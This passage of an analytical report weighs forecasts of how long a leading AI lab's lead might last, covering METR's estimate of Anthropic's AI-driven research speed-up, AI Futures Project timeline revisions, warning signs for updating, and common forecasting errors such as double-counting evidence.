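| METR's pilot | More weight on the steady case | Whether one lab speeds up or all do, and everything learned in 2026 |
| Clark | Chips matter more and staff less | Whether the successor arrives any faster, and when rivals can do the same |
| AI Futures Project | More weight on the accelerating case | How much AI speeds up followers |

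Simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. From their full model, they kept only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, the figure they derived from METR's assessment of Anthropic. The median date in those simulations was February 2027. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, the predictions were later.

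The forecast therefore depends heavily on the estimated AI speed-up of 1.7. Other readings of METR's evidence put the speed-up as low as 1.2, and METR guessed at AI's share of the acceleration. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. The model may have been wrong, but the measurement may also be too high, so it is sensible to move the forecast only part of the way toward what a speed-up of 1.7 would imply.

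The group's recent record also supports caution about exact dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure later revised to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that replaces human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change, but the forecasts changed sharply three months later.

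The lead would remain uncertain even with a correct forecast of automation. In the worked example, raising the probability of the accelerating case from 35% to 60% lengthens the expected lead by only about two weeks. Lifland and colleagues think that if American labs train a superhuman researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Such a theft could more than cancel the lead gained from acceleration.

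### Signs that should change the forecast

Some developments would justify new probabilities well before the end of 2028:

| Sign | How to respond |
|---|---|
| One company holds first place on the ECI for more than six months | Raise the chance that a company's lead lasts, since only GPT-4 has done this |
| One more ECI point raises a lab's research effort by more than the 15% threshold | Move probability to the accelerating case |
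| An independent assessment finds a similar AI speed-up at a follower | Raise the follower's own pace, which shortens the lead |
| The gap between American and Chinese models keeps growing after labs restrict access | Move probability to slow copying |
| A follower obtains a leader's weights or training recipe | Cut the lead sharply, by more if the follower has the chips to build on what it took |
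| Labs wait longer before releasing their best models | Stop relying on public scores alone |
| A waiting period binds American labs but not Chinese ones | Subtract the progress lost, not the full length of the wait |

One new model is weak evidence for any of these changes. In July, Kimi K3 made the American lead look like a few weeks, but by November people were discussing delays at Chinese labs. Updating on a three-month average would have avoided most of that swing.

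### Where forecasts go wrong

Forecasters can easily count one piece of evidence several times. METR's assessment of Anthropic led to news reports, commentary and the new forecast from the AI Futures Project, but someone who reads all of them has still seen one study of one company, with much of its evidence redacted. Calculations can also double-count. The measured Chinese lag already includes the effects of scarce chips, so adding months for export controls would count those effects twice, unless the controls were about to change.

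Nearly everyone with detailed knowledge also has an interest in the answer. Anthropic sells AI and wants tighter controls on China, Sacks opposes an approval regime, and the AI Futures Project wants development to pause. Their actions are often better evidence than their arguments. Delaying a model for six weeks is costly, so it is stronger evidence of Anthropic's intentions than an essay. But two months after Amodei called for a slowdown, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as the year before.

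An investor can make a different mistake by treating a lead in capability as a lead in profit. Anthropic set the ECI record in the same month it sold shares to the public at $83, and within about two weeks the price had briefly fallen below that. OpenAI kept the largest audience even though it repeatedly lost first place. A forecast for an investor should therefore predict revenue or profit directly, with its own date and rules for settling the answer.
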